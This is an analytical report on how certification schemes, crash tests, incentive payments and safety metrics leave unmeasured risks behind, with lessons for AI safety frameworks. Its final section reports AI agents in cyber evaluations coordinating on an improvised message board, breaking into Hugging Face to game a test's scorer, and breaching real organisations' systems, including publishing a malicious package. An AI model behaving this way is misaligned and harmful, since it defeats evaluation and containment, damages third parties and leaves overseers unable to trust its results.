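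Evidence that certification diverted resources from the risks it left out is harder to find. Shapiro complained that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars on documentation, and Smith agreed that rewriting design documents for evaluators was expensive. But this spending came at the expense of those risks only if Microsoft would otherwise have used the money to address them, for example by building defences against hostile e-mail. Neither Shapiro nor Smith offered evidence on whether it would have.

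### Whether higher levels go with safer products

Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and scores their severity. Their software matched products by maker, name and version, and 89% of the matches in a manually checked sample were right. They linked 362 certificates, about 7%, to at least one flaw. The true share is probably higher, because many flaws never reach the database. Smartcard makers seldom use it, so the researchers left smartcards out of their statistical tests.

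They then checked whether products evaluated more strictly had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means stricter evaluation went with fewer or less severe flaws.

| What the evaluation graded | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
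| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

A product's EAL has almost no relation to the number of flaws later reported in it. Flaws in products with higher levels did tend to be less severe, as one would expect if closer examination removes some of the worst mistakes. But careful companies may both write better code and seek higher levels, and different kinds of product tend to reach different levels. Popular products also attract more researchers looking for flaws. Adding procedures for fixing flaws, as Microsoft had for Windows 2000, was not associated with fewer or less severe reported flaws, perhaps because a company with a good reporting process publishes more of its flaws.

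Janovsky and colleagues counted flaws anywhere in a product, inside or outside the evaluated boundary. Their figures therefore cannot show whether the examined parts improved while the rest stayed the same or got worse, which is a major limitation for judging displacement. The figures are still slight evidence against severe displacement. If reaching a higher level had taken a lot of needed attention away from the rest of a product, products at higher levels should have had more flaws overall, and they didn't.

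Patel offers more direct evidence that evaluation improves products. If a profile requires a device to store its own audit records and the device can't, rewriting documents won't help, and the vendor has to supply new firmware, change what it claims or give up. The laboratory's search for known weaknesses also reliably catches outdated components, if the vendor lists its components honestly. Patel's account rests on one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he makes no claim about how often such fixes happen. The improvement he describes is selective, because evaluators can force changes only inside the boundary.

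### Flaws inside the certified boundary

Some of the worst failures occurred in components that the certificates covered. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The flaw let attackers recover private keys. The affected chips had certificates at high assurance levels, for which evaluators had judged them resistant even to highly capable attackers. The certificates named the faulty RSA library as part of the product.

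In the ROCA case, evaluators examined the right component in great depth and missed the flaw, so a wider scope would not have helped. The buyers were wrong to trust the keys, but they had good reason to think that an expert had checked them. ROCA is thus evidence of neither a coverage gap nor displacement.

The flaw spread because certified products contain other certified products. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Estonia's identity cards used an affected library, but the government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. An incident notice had gone to every EU member state in June, but it named different products and did not alert the Estonians. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) later identified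 only a dozen certified components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely.

A security gap can also arise between two certificates when one certified product depends on another. A group of flaws called Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which had both a Common Criteria certificate and a FIPS 140 validation. The card used a certified cryptographic toolkit that included both secure and fast functions. The toolkit's security target stated that the fast functions were not protected against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The card's makers probably used the fast functions by mistake. Evaluators had described the toolkit correctly, but the weakness arose when somebody else combined it with the card.

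Patel gives an example from the payment industry. Researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device, the keypad on which a shopper types a card's PIN, by making a small hole in the casing and using a paperclip to tap a data line inside. Apparently none of the evaluators had thought of anything so simple. Patel blames the limited depth of the search rather than its scope. Nobody can write down the steps for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time, and a vendor is free to choose a less inquisitive laboratory. Any certificate is weak evidence of security if the people seeking it can choose who evaluates the product and for how long.

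### Why the United States dropped the levels

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the American scheme managed by the NSA, no longer grades products by EAL. *EAL Certification is Dead*, a blog post by the security vendor Forum Systems, dates the start of the change to October 2009. It attributes this to vendors who drew narrow boundaries to get through evaluation quickly, then advertised a high level without mentioning the boundary. Black Box, another vendor, reports that NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013 because it wanted "achievable, repeatable, testable" results. Under the old system, two products could hold the same level for quite different functions, which made them hard to compare. These explanations come from outsiders, but *Evaluation Assurance Level*, an entry in NIST's official glossary, confirms that NIAP switched to protection profiles.

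NIAP's replacement is exact conformance, which requires every product in a class, such as firewalls, to meet the same profile, with nothing added or left out. The profile also prescribes the tests. A vendor can no longer drop an awkward function from its claims and keep the certificate. The remaining coverage gaps are in the profile itself, so they are the same for every competitor.

The change made evaluations shallower. Evaluators working under these profiles assume an attacker with basic skills, public knowledge and little time. They also test requirements one by one, so they may never see a flaw that appears only when two functions interact. According to Patel, even within the profile, they test less thoroughly where testing is harder. They can easily test a device that receives connections, because they control the computer at the other end. Testing the connections that the device starts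 is much harder, yet the certificate records the same pass for both.

atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) put the objection most sharply. The company runs an evaluation laboratory, and the author, with 30 years in security, wrote that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". A laboratory that sells expert judgement has an interest in saying so. Patel's account suggests that he was half right, since prescribed tests do catch false claims, such as the three missing encryption options, but are poor at finding attacks that nobody has listed.

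It is unknown whether American products became safer after the change. Janovsky and colleagues compared stricter evaluations with looser ones, not products from before and after NIAP's switch. The change is still useful evidence about tiers, because the people running the American scheme had used levels for years when they decided that a common scope mattered more to buyers than a higher level.

### When the certified version falls behind

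A certificate names an exact version of a product, so it starts to lose value when the vendor publishes a security patch. Operators can install the patch and no longer run the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. The Common Criteria has a maintenance procedure for extending a certificate to a minor update, but Patel observes that it is much slower than attackers are. The certificate also doesn't reflect later changes to a product's settings. For example, an administrator might enable an old encryption method for one outdated computer and forget to turn it off.

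NIAP requires every cryptographic algorithm that NIST can test to have its own validation, separate from the Common Criteria certificate. If the vendor's current software includes a patch newer than that validation, the laboratory cannot accept the algorithm, however well it works. Vendors therefore have a reason not to change validated cryptographic code.

In the sec-certs data, 59% of the known flaws in certified products appeared in a database after the product's certification date, too late for the evaluators to find them there. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products that had acquired a known flaw since certification. One update, issued three years after the certificate, fixed three flaws that were already public before the original certification. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Several updates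 dismissed flaws as outside the evaluated boundary and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

All of this is decay after the audit, which the patch dilemma can turn into displacement. Suppose a hospital would normally patch its firewall within a week, but waits six months because its contract demands a certified version. The certificate then leaves the hospital exposed for months longer to a flaw that the evaluators never examined. This is the clearest route to displacement in the Common Criteria record. Patel writes that some operators patch and lose conformance while others stay conformant and exposed, but he gives no figures for either group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

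Vendors saw early that needing a new evaluation after every fix could give them a reason to delay patches. Microsoft had evaluators examine its process for responding to flaws in Windows 2000, and RCPmag took this to mean that the system would not need re-evaluation each time it was fixed. If so, approving the process removed part of the reason for delay.

### Web trust seals

Even a certificate that changes nobody's behaviour can mislead if it attracts untrustworthy applicants. In the late 1990s, organisations began selling seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined the two best-known seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, across roughly half a million popular sites.

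His measurements came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new e-mail address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that address received. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
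| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was on about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

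Edelman's explanation is self-selection. Dubious sites have much to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. By his count, it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring a single member to change anything. The membership also got worse over time. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, against 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. But the study was not designed to detect displacement. Edelman had no measurements from the earlier years, so he applied each site's current rating to the whole period. The trend can therefore show that less trustworthy sites joined, but not that any site became careless after getting its seal.

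TRUSTe's rules also had a large gap. They covered privacy policies and the handling of personal data, but set no limit on how many e-mails a site could send and did not mention spyware. A site that sent its users hundreds of e-mails a week could therefore deserve its seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, as Edelman believes many did, were falsely reassured.

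TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion after Edelman circulated a draft. It replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures are TRUSTe's own, and a required change might be as small as a new sentence in a privacy policy. But they don't contradict Edelman's, because if many poor sites apply and each improves a little, certification does some good even though certified sites remain worse than average.

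BBBOnLine looks better in the table, and its checks were stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, and to have handled complaints satisfactorily. With only three untrustworthy members, though, the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate was worse for BBBOnLine members than for other sites, but that difference was not significant either. The stricter checks also created a backlog of applications. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy seals and then closed the programme to new applicants.

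## Before-and-after measurements in cars, clinics and schools

None of the certification studies could show whether the parts outside a certificate's scope had got worse. Researchers in car safety, medicine and education have measured rewarded and unrewarded parts separately, and they mostly found that improvement was concentrated in the rewarded parts. The best evidence that rewarded work displaced unrewarded work comes from English family practice. The effect there was small and took up to three years to appear, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how care would have developed without the rewards.

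### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its oldest test, introduced in 1995, sends a vehicle at 40 mph into a barrier that overlaps 40% of its width on the driver's side. By 2012 almost every model earned a good rating. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of those good-rated vehicles involved a smaller overlap, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). In 2012 the institute added a "small overlap" test, in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, as when the front corner of a car strikes a tree. This kind of impact bypasses most of the car's main front structure.

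Only about 10% of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. Carmakers soon began redesigning their vehicles, and *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes three kinds of change: a stronger cabin, fender structures that absorb energy, and added parts that make the car slide sideways off the barrier. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

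The institute's engineers noticed that some of the new reinforcements were only on the driver's side. Kelsey Mays of Cars.com asked every major carmaker whether it had reinforced only one side (*Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*). Honda said both sides of its cars gave the same protection. Toyota called the information proprietary, and Nissan, Ford and General Motors did not reply.

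The institute then ran the small overlap test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for driver protection. Only one performed at a good level. The table, from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), gives the provisional ratings and compares intrusion, which is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the cabin.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with driver's side |
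|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more |

*Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) attributes most of the difference in ratings to intrusion. The RAV4's door came open in the crash, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off completely. These two were also the only vehicles that looked different on the left and right once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used a stronger material on the driver's side, or added a few millimetres of thickness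 that nobody could see. A visual inspection would therefore have found only two of the four weak passenger sides.

The small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between tests, so Honda's answer to Cars.com was fair. The Encore lost its good rating because of its airbags. One-sided reinforcement probably explains the other four of the seven results.

David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, was not surprised that carmakers had begun with the side that the institute tested. He said the institute had encouraged driver-side fixes in the short term, if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. Every car on the road has a driver, but many have no front passenger. The institute's spokesman, Russ Rader, had told Cars.com that carmakers might find it faster to start with the driver's side if a model's next full redesign was years away. Without a driver-side fix,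 such models may have gone unimproved until the redesign.

### Why the passenger side counts as selective improvement

None of the seven tests measured the passenger side before the carmakers reinforced the driver's side, so they can't rule out a decline. But strengthening one side of a car does not weaken the other, and nobody has suggested that a carmaker removed anything from the passenger side to pay for the work, so the passenger side most likely stayed as it was. The test displaced work on the passenger side only if carmakers would have strengthened that side sooner without the institute's test. That seems unlikely, since before the test few of them had built cars that protected even the driver well in such crashes.

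A spot check provides the best evidence that testing caused the difference between the two sides. Besides the small overlap tests, the institute ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. The RAV4 thus protected the same passenger well in one kind of crash and badly in another. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, told IIHS that many cars are built for the world market, and that countries where people drive on the left run the 40% test on the driver's side, which is the passenger side in America. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. Foreign testers had therefore unintentionally helped protect American passengers, but only in the kind of crash that the 40% test covers.

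The test seems to have helped drivers a lot. Researchers at the institute compared police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and for who was driving. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated ones were 12% less likely to be killed, those in acceptable-rated ones 11% less likely and those in marginal-rated ones 5% less likely. The effect on small overlap crashes is probably larger, because crash records don't identify them and the figures cover every frontal crash. But makers who did well in this test may also have built safer cars in other ways. Moving from acceptable to good was associated with a further reduction of only one percentage point, which shows how little the top level of a standard can add. The researchers left out passengers because the passenger seat is so often empty, so no comparable estimate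 exists for them.

The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its highest award. In IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), no car in the first group had a structural rating below acceptable, and the most common problem was inconsistent airbag protection. Mueller thought some manufacturers had reacted to the 2016 study, which said the institute might add such a test. In 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, compared with one of seven in 2016, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different models.

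Some manufacturers were slower. Ford reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that it then earned a poor passenger-side rating, with the worst structural damage in its group. That looks like selective improvement, but not every bad passenger-side result does. FenderBender's *Crash tests reveal range of problems for midsize SUVs* (2018) reports that six of eight midsize models were rated good or acceptable on the passenger side. The other two, the Ford Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee, had designs going back to 2011 and were weak on both sides, with only marginal driver's-side ratings according to *Ford Explorer, Jeep Cherokee Brick IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test*. By 2023 virtually every vehicle the institute tested earned good ratings on both sides.

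### How the rear seat fell behind without getting worse

When the institute designed its 1995 test, it put a dummy only in the driver's seat. That was reasonable because the rear seat was then safer in a frontal crash, where the main danger was that the front of the cabin would crumple.

Drivers in most vehicles are nearly 50% less likely to be killed in a frontal crash than they were 25 years earlier, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). Cabins now barely deform in the 40% overlap test. Front seats also have airbags, belts that tighten as soon as a crash begins, and force limiters that then let out some webbing to protect the chest. Rear seats have no airbags in front of them, and their belts generally lack the tightening and force-limiting features, according to IIHS's *Rear-seat occupant protection hasn't kept pace with the front*.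 In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, belted people in the rear are 46% more likely to be fatally injured than belted people in front.

That figure could arise even if the rear-seat risk stayed constant, so it isn't clear evidence of neglect. If the risk was once 100 in the front and 73 in the rear, in arbitrary units, halving only the front risk would make the rear seat 46% more dangerous than the front, although nobody in it would be worse off. IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* (2023) describes broadly this pattern, in which the front had become safer and the rear had not become less safe. It adds that the back is still the safest place for young children, because an inflating front airbag can injure them.

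In 2022 the institute added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. All 15 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings in the original test. In the new version, only the Ford Escape and Volvo XC40 earned a good rating, and nine were rated poor. None of the five small cars tested the following year earned a good rating. Four of 13 midsize SUVs did, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*.

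A good result in one untested area did not predict a good result in another. The Hyundai Tucson, the best of the seven SUVs in the 2016 passenger-side test, was rated poor in the rear-seat test. The Escape, rated poor for the front passenger in 2018, was one of the two rated good for the rear. The comparison is loose because the models had changed between tests. Still, it counts against inferring how a company treats other omitted risks from how it treats one.

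The institute told Michigan Public (2026) that it found the problem by going back to injury data from real crashes. The test results could not have revealed it because they showed only how well drivers fared. IIHS (2026) now requires a good result in the revised test for either of its awards. By March, 63 vehicles had qualified, including the Tucson but no minivans. The passenger-side gap lasted about five years before the institute began testing for it, and the rear-seat gap lasted 27 years.

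### Family doctors and the activities nobody paid for

In 2004 the United Kingdom began paying family doctors partly by results. The Quality and Outcomes Framework linked up to 25% of their income to 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. A practice earned points based on the share of eligible patients for whom it had met a target. Points usually started at 40% of patients and stopped increasing at an upper limit, so improvement beyond that limit earned nothing more. In 2007 the maximum score was worth about £31,000 per doctor.

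Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, tested whether doctors had neglected work outside the scheme. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in England to study 42 activities, 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded. They separated measurements, such as blood pressure checks, from prescribing. For each activity, they fitted a trend to the three years from April 2000 to March 2003, projected it forward, and compared it with what practices did in the first and third years of the scheme. The table gives the difference between actual and projected results, in percentage points of eligible patients.

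| Group of activities | Year 1 (2004–05) | Year 3 (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement (17) | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unrewarded measurement (9) | +0.3 (not significant) | −5.6 |
| Rewarded prescribing (6) | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing (10) | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.7 |

In the first year, rewarded work improved and unrewarded work continued much as before, which is selective improvement. By the third year, unrewarded work had fallen below its earlier trend. This shortfall counts as displacement if the trend would have continued without the rewards.

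Care outside the scheme was still improving. Unrewarded measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years, faster than rewarded measurement, which had levelled off. For example, practices had recorded the blood sugar of 46% of patients with high blood pressure in 2002–03 and 78% in 2006–07. Doran and colleagues nevertheless count this as one of the largest shortfalls, 9.9 points after statistical adjustment, because the earlier trend would have led to 91%. A few unrewarded activities declined slightly. For example, the share of patients without a spleen who had received a pneumococcal vaccine fell from 28.9% to 26.9% over the same period.

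The result therefore depends on the projection. Doran and colleagues checked it by using the first two years to predict the third, and found only small errors. But that check covers a forecast one year ahead, while the main comparison uses one four years ahead. Improvement tends to slow as rates approach 100%, and six of the rewarded activities also ended significantly below their projections. Nine rewarded measurement activities had projections above 90% for the third year, and they ended between 2.5 points below and 2.6 points above them. The three unrewarded measurement activities with projections that high ended 4.3 to 9.9 points below them. That difference suggests payment mattered, but it does not show how much of the shortfall was due to neglect, because payment was keeping the rewarded group's results higher. The scheme also started everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices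 for comparison.

Critics suggested that the rewarded activities might have been the ones doctors valued more. Doran (2011) replied that the four activities with the highest rates before the scheme were not among those it later rewarded. He also argued that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just as the payments began.

The gains also need some discounting. Five of the six largest involved recording whether patients smoked, an easy task that few practices had done consistently. Some practices may already have been asking patients and only started writing down the answers. Practices reached the upper payment limits for most activities in the first year, which may be why progress then stalled.

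By the third year, the rewarded activities were on average about three and a half points above trend and the unrewarded ones about three and a half points below it, weighted by the number of activities. Whether patients gained overall depends on how much each activity matters to health and how much other care resembled the 19 unrewarded activities. The researchers had selected those 19 partly because records of them existed. In a Harvard thesis that treats the scheme as a multitask problem, Richardson found that overall quality improved in heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease over the first two to three years. He also argues that doctors divided their effort inefficiently before the scheme, so shifting some of it could improve care.

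The scheme's benefits for unrewarded care seem to have been limited to patients with a condition it covered. Doran and colleagues cite two earlier studies of smaller groups of patients. Campbell and colleagues found some first-year improvement in unrewarded care for patients whose condition was in the scheme, while Steel and colleagues found none for conditions outside it. A patient with diabetes is already in the room for a rewarded check, so further tests take little extra effort, but a patient with osteoporosis may have no such appointment. Prescribing for osteoporosis had the largest shortfall, 12.8 points. Doran and colleagues excluded patients from the figures for an unrewarded activity if the scheme paid for the same activity under another of their conditions, so their averages omit one way the scheme could have helped.

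The theory predicts the most displacement soon after a requirement arrives, but here it appeared only later. Practices may have worked extra hours at first and then stopped, or may have gradually organised themselves around the patients who earned them payments. The later shortfall may also be partly an artefact of the projection, since errors grow the further ahead it goes.

### Pupils near the pass mark

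Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, American states judged schools largely by the proportion of pupils who reached a pass mark in reading and mathematics. A school's result rose when pupils moved from just below the mark to just above it, but not when very weak pupils improved and remained below it, even though they may have learned more.

In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) looked for the effect in Chicago, which had introduced a similar policy of its own in 1996. They compared score changes among pupils of different ability. After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range improved. The least academically advantaged pupils did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. Viadero (2007) reports Neal's view that the formula for judging a school affects how teachers divide their effort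 between pupils.

Some teachers said they did this deliberately. Neal and Schanzenbach's presentation of the study (2012) quotes one teacher from press coverage: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Teachers were also told to cross off pupils who would pass if they took the test the next day. The presentation also cites Booher-Jennings's interviews in Texas about how teachers had changed their behaviour.

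However, scores are only indirect evidence of attention. The researchers did not measure how teachers spent their time, and a pupil who gets less help may still keep up through better textbooks or help at home. The weakest pupils' scores also did not fall, but only failed to rise. This means that other pupils improved without the weakest losing out, unless the weakest would otherwise have improved too, as they might have if their teachers had spread the extra effort evenly.

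Unlike the passenger side of a car, these pupils were all tested, but the reward was based only on changes that crossed the pass mark. More testing would not have helped them, but giving credit for progress at every level might have.

The Chicago study cannot show whether subjects outside the tests, such as history or art, lost teaching time, because both subjects it covered counted towards a school's result. Neal and Schanzenbach refer to a large body of earlier work that deals partly with gaming and argues that testing changes how much time teachers give to different topics. In VoxEU's *Many US children are left behind by design*, they present their own work as evidence that testing also influences whom teachers teach.

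### What AI standards have in common with the three schemes

The effects on unrewarded work ranged from a benefit to a modest loss.

| Case | Rewarded part | Unrewarded part | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front passenger, 40% overlap | Good | Good in both vehicles checked | Spillover from foreign tests |
| Front passenger, small overlap | All seven good for the driver | One of seven good | Selective improvement |
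| Rear seat | Driver's risk of death down nearly 50% in 25 years | No less safe, but overtaken | Selective improvement |
| Doctors, first year | 4 to 15 points above trend | No significant change | Selective improvement |
| Doctors, third year | 3 to 4 points above trend | 2 to 6 points below trend | Displacement, if the trend would have held |
| Chicago pupils | Gains in the middle | No gains among the weakest | Selective improvement, possibly displacement |

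AI standards are most like crash tests when developers know the test conditions in advance and can fix the tested case without fixing similar ones. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons in English without improving its answers to the same questions in other languages. The spot check on the RAV4 suggests that a second tester with a slightly different scope can protect people the first one overlooked. But if all testers agree to check the same hazards with the same methods, developers have no outside reason of this kind to look further.

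Safety teams face the same shortage of time as doctors. Anthropic's three-monthly testing rule crowded out better tests, much as a check that doctors are paid to do can fill an appointment. Doran and colleagues thought that the British scheme's large payments and the computer prompts during consultations might have worsened the neglect of other care, while its wide range of indicators, its lack of penalties and other quality programmes might have limited it. Few AI frameworks tie a fixed share of income to a result, which should make neglect less severe than it was among doctors. But most concentrate on a handful of severe hazards, whereas the British scheme had 146 indicators, and that narrower focus should make neglect worse. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

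The pass mark is like a tier of protection, in that progress short of either earns no credit, but unlike a capability threshold, which developers have reason to stay below.

All three fields also had records that AI mostly lacks. Doctors kept notes on patients whose care earned them no reward, schools tested pupils whose progress earned the school nothing, and the police reported crashes regardless of the car's rating. AI companies seldom publish consistent yearly figures for their work on each risk, and the catastrophes their frameworks address, unlike traffic deaths, are too rare to track by counting. Without such figures, nobody outside a company could detect a loss as small as the one among doctors.

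## Accident investigations: harm from outside the measured area

Accident investigations partly make up for the missing figures, because investigators can read internal messages, budgets and alarm logs that companies rarely publish. The best-known older case is an oil refinery whose owner watched injuries closely but gave much less attention to the risk of explosions. In 2026 AI developers also had accidents, while they were measuring a danger they already took seriously.

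### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, when a tower overfilled. Flammable liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), drew on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

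Refinery engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials under control. The Board's chair told reporters that BP measured its safety record by injuries to individuals, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The Board also found that the refinery's safety campaigns, goals and rewards concentrated on injury figures and workers' behaviour. A manager could improve those figures by preventing falls, but replacing a worn pipe would barely change them.

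At the Board's urging, BP formed and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that personal injury rates had improved significantly before the explosion, but that process safety was poor. The panel's consultants described thinning pipes that staff had ignored and equipment tests that were overdue or badly done, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

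The panel's summary, quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, also concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The rates falsely reassured the managers who collected them, even though those managers had reasons for doubt. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports that 23 people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the disaster, and that the refinery had released hazardous material many times.

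Injury counts are a poor guide to explosion risk because explosions are rare. Suppose neglect raises a refinery's yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. The chance of going ten years without one drops only from 95% to 82%, so the refinery will probably have no major explosion in that time either way. Over the same ten years, a campaign against slips and falls could halve the injury rate and make the plant seem safer.

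It is harder to show that counting injuries took effort away from process safety. The Board also blamed cost-cutting by BP and by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. CBS News reported that BP ordered a 25% budget cut soon after the two companies merged in 1998. Process safety might therefore have declined even if nobody had counted injuries. When budgets were cut, managers may have protected the work that affected the injury figures, which would be displacement. But preventing falls is also cheaper than replacing pipes and vessels, so the cuts could have hurt process safety most whatever BP measured.

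The Board's most direct claim that attention had been displaced was about the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It wrote that OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates "has resulted in reduced attention" to rare catastrophes. OSHA had done only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents there between 1985 and 2005. A refinery that prevents more falls moves down the inspection list, even if its risk of a catastrophe hasn't changed. OSHA's enforcement director replied that the agency had worked hard to direct its resources where they were needed. With few process-safety inspectors, a regulator might have visited just as rarely without the injury figures. Only inspection counts from before the policy could settle that question.

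The Baker Panel found "material deficiencies" at all five of BP's American refineries, including Texas City, where the explosion happened. That makes it less likely that Texas City was an isolated case. But one would also want evidence from similar companies that tracked process safety directly before blaming the injury measure.

### A capability test that became an attack

An AI agent is a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The company's frontier safety framework tracked cyber capability, and such tests help it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full capability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models.

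Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

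The agents were trying to game the test. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The check the agents were trying to fool was not in OpenAI's version of the scorer, so they gained nothing.

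OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. The table follows the timeline in the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of the July response did not know of it |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
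| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

### Breaches that Anthropic had not noticed

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped its attack after identifying its target as real.

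Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. Neither company noticed until the review, and neither had the first two victims Anthropic managed to reach.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have detected the incidents. Later in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

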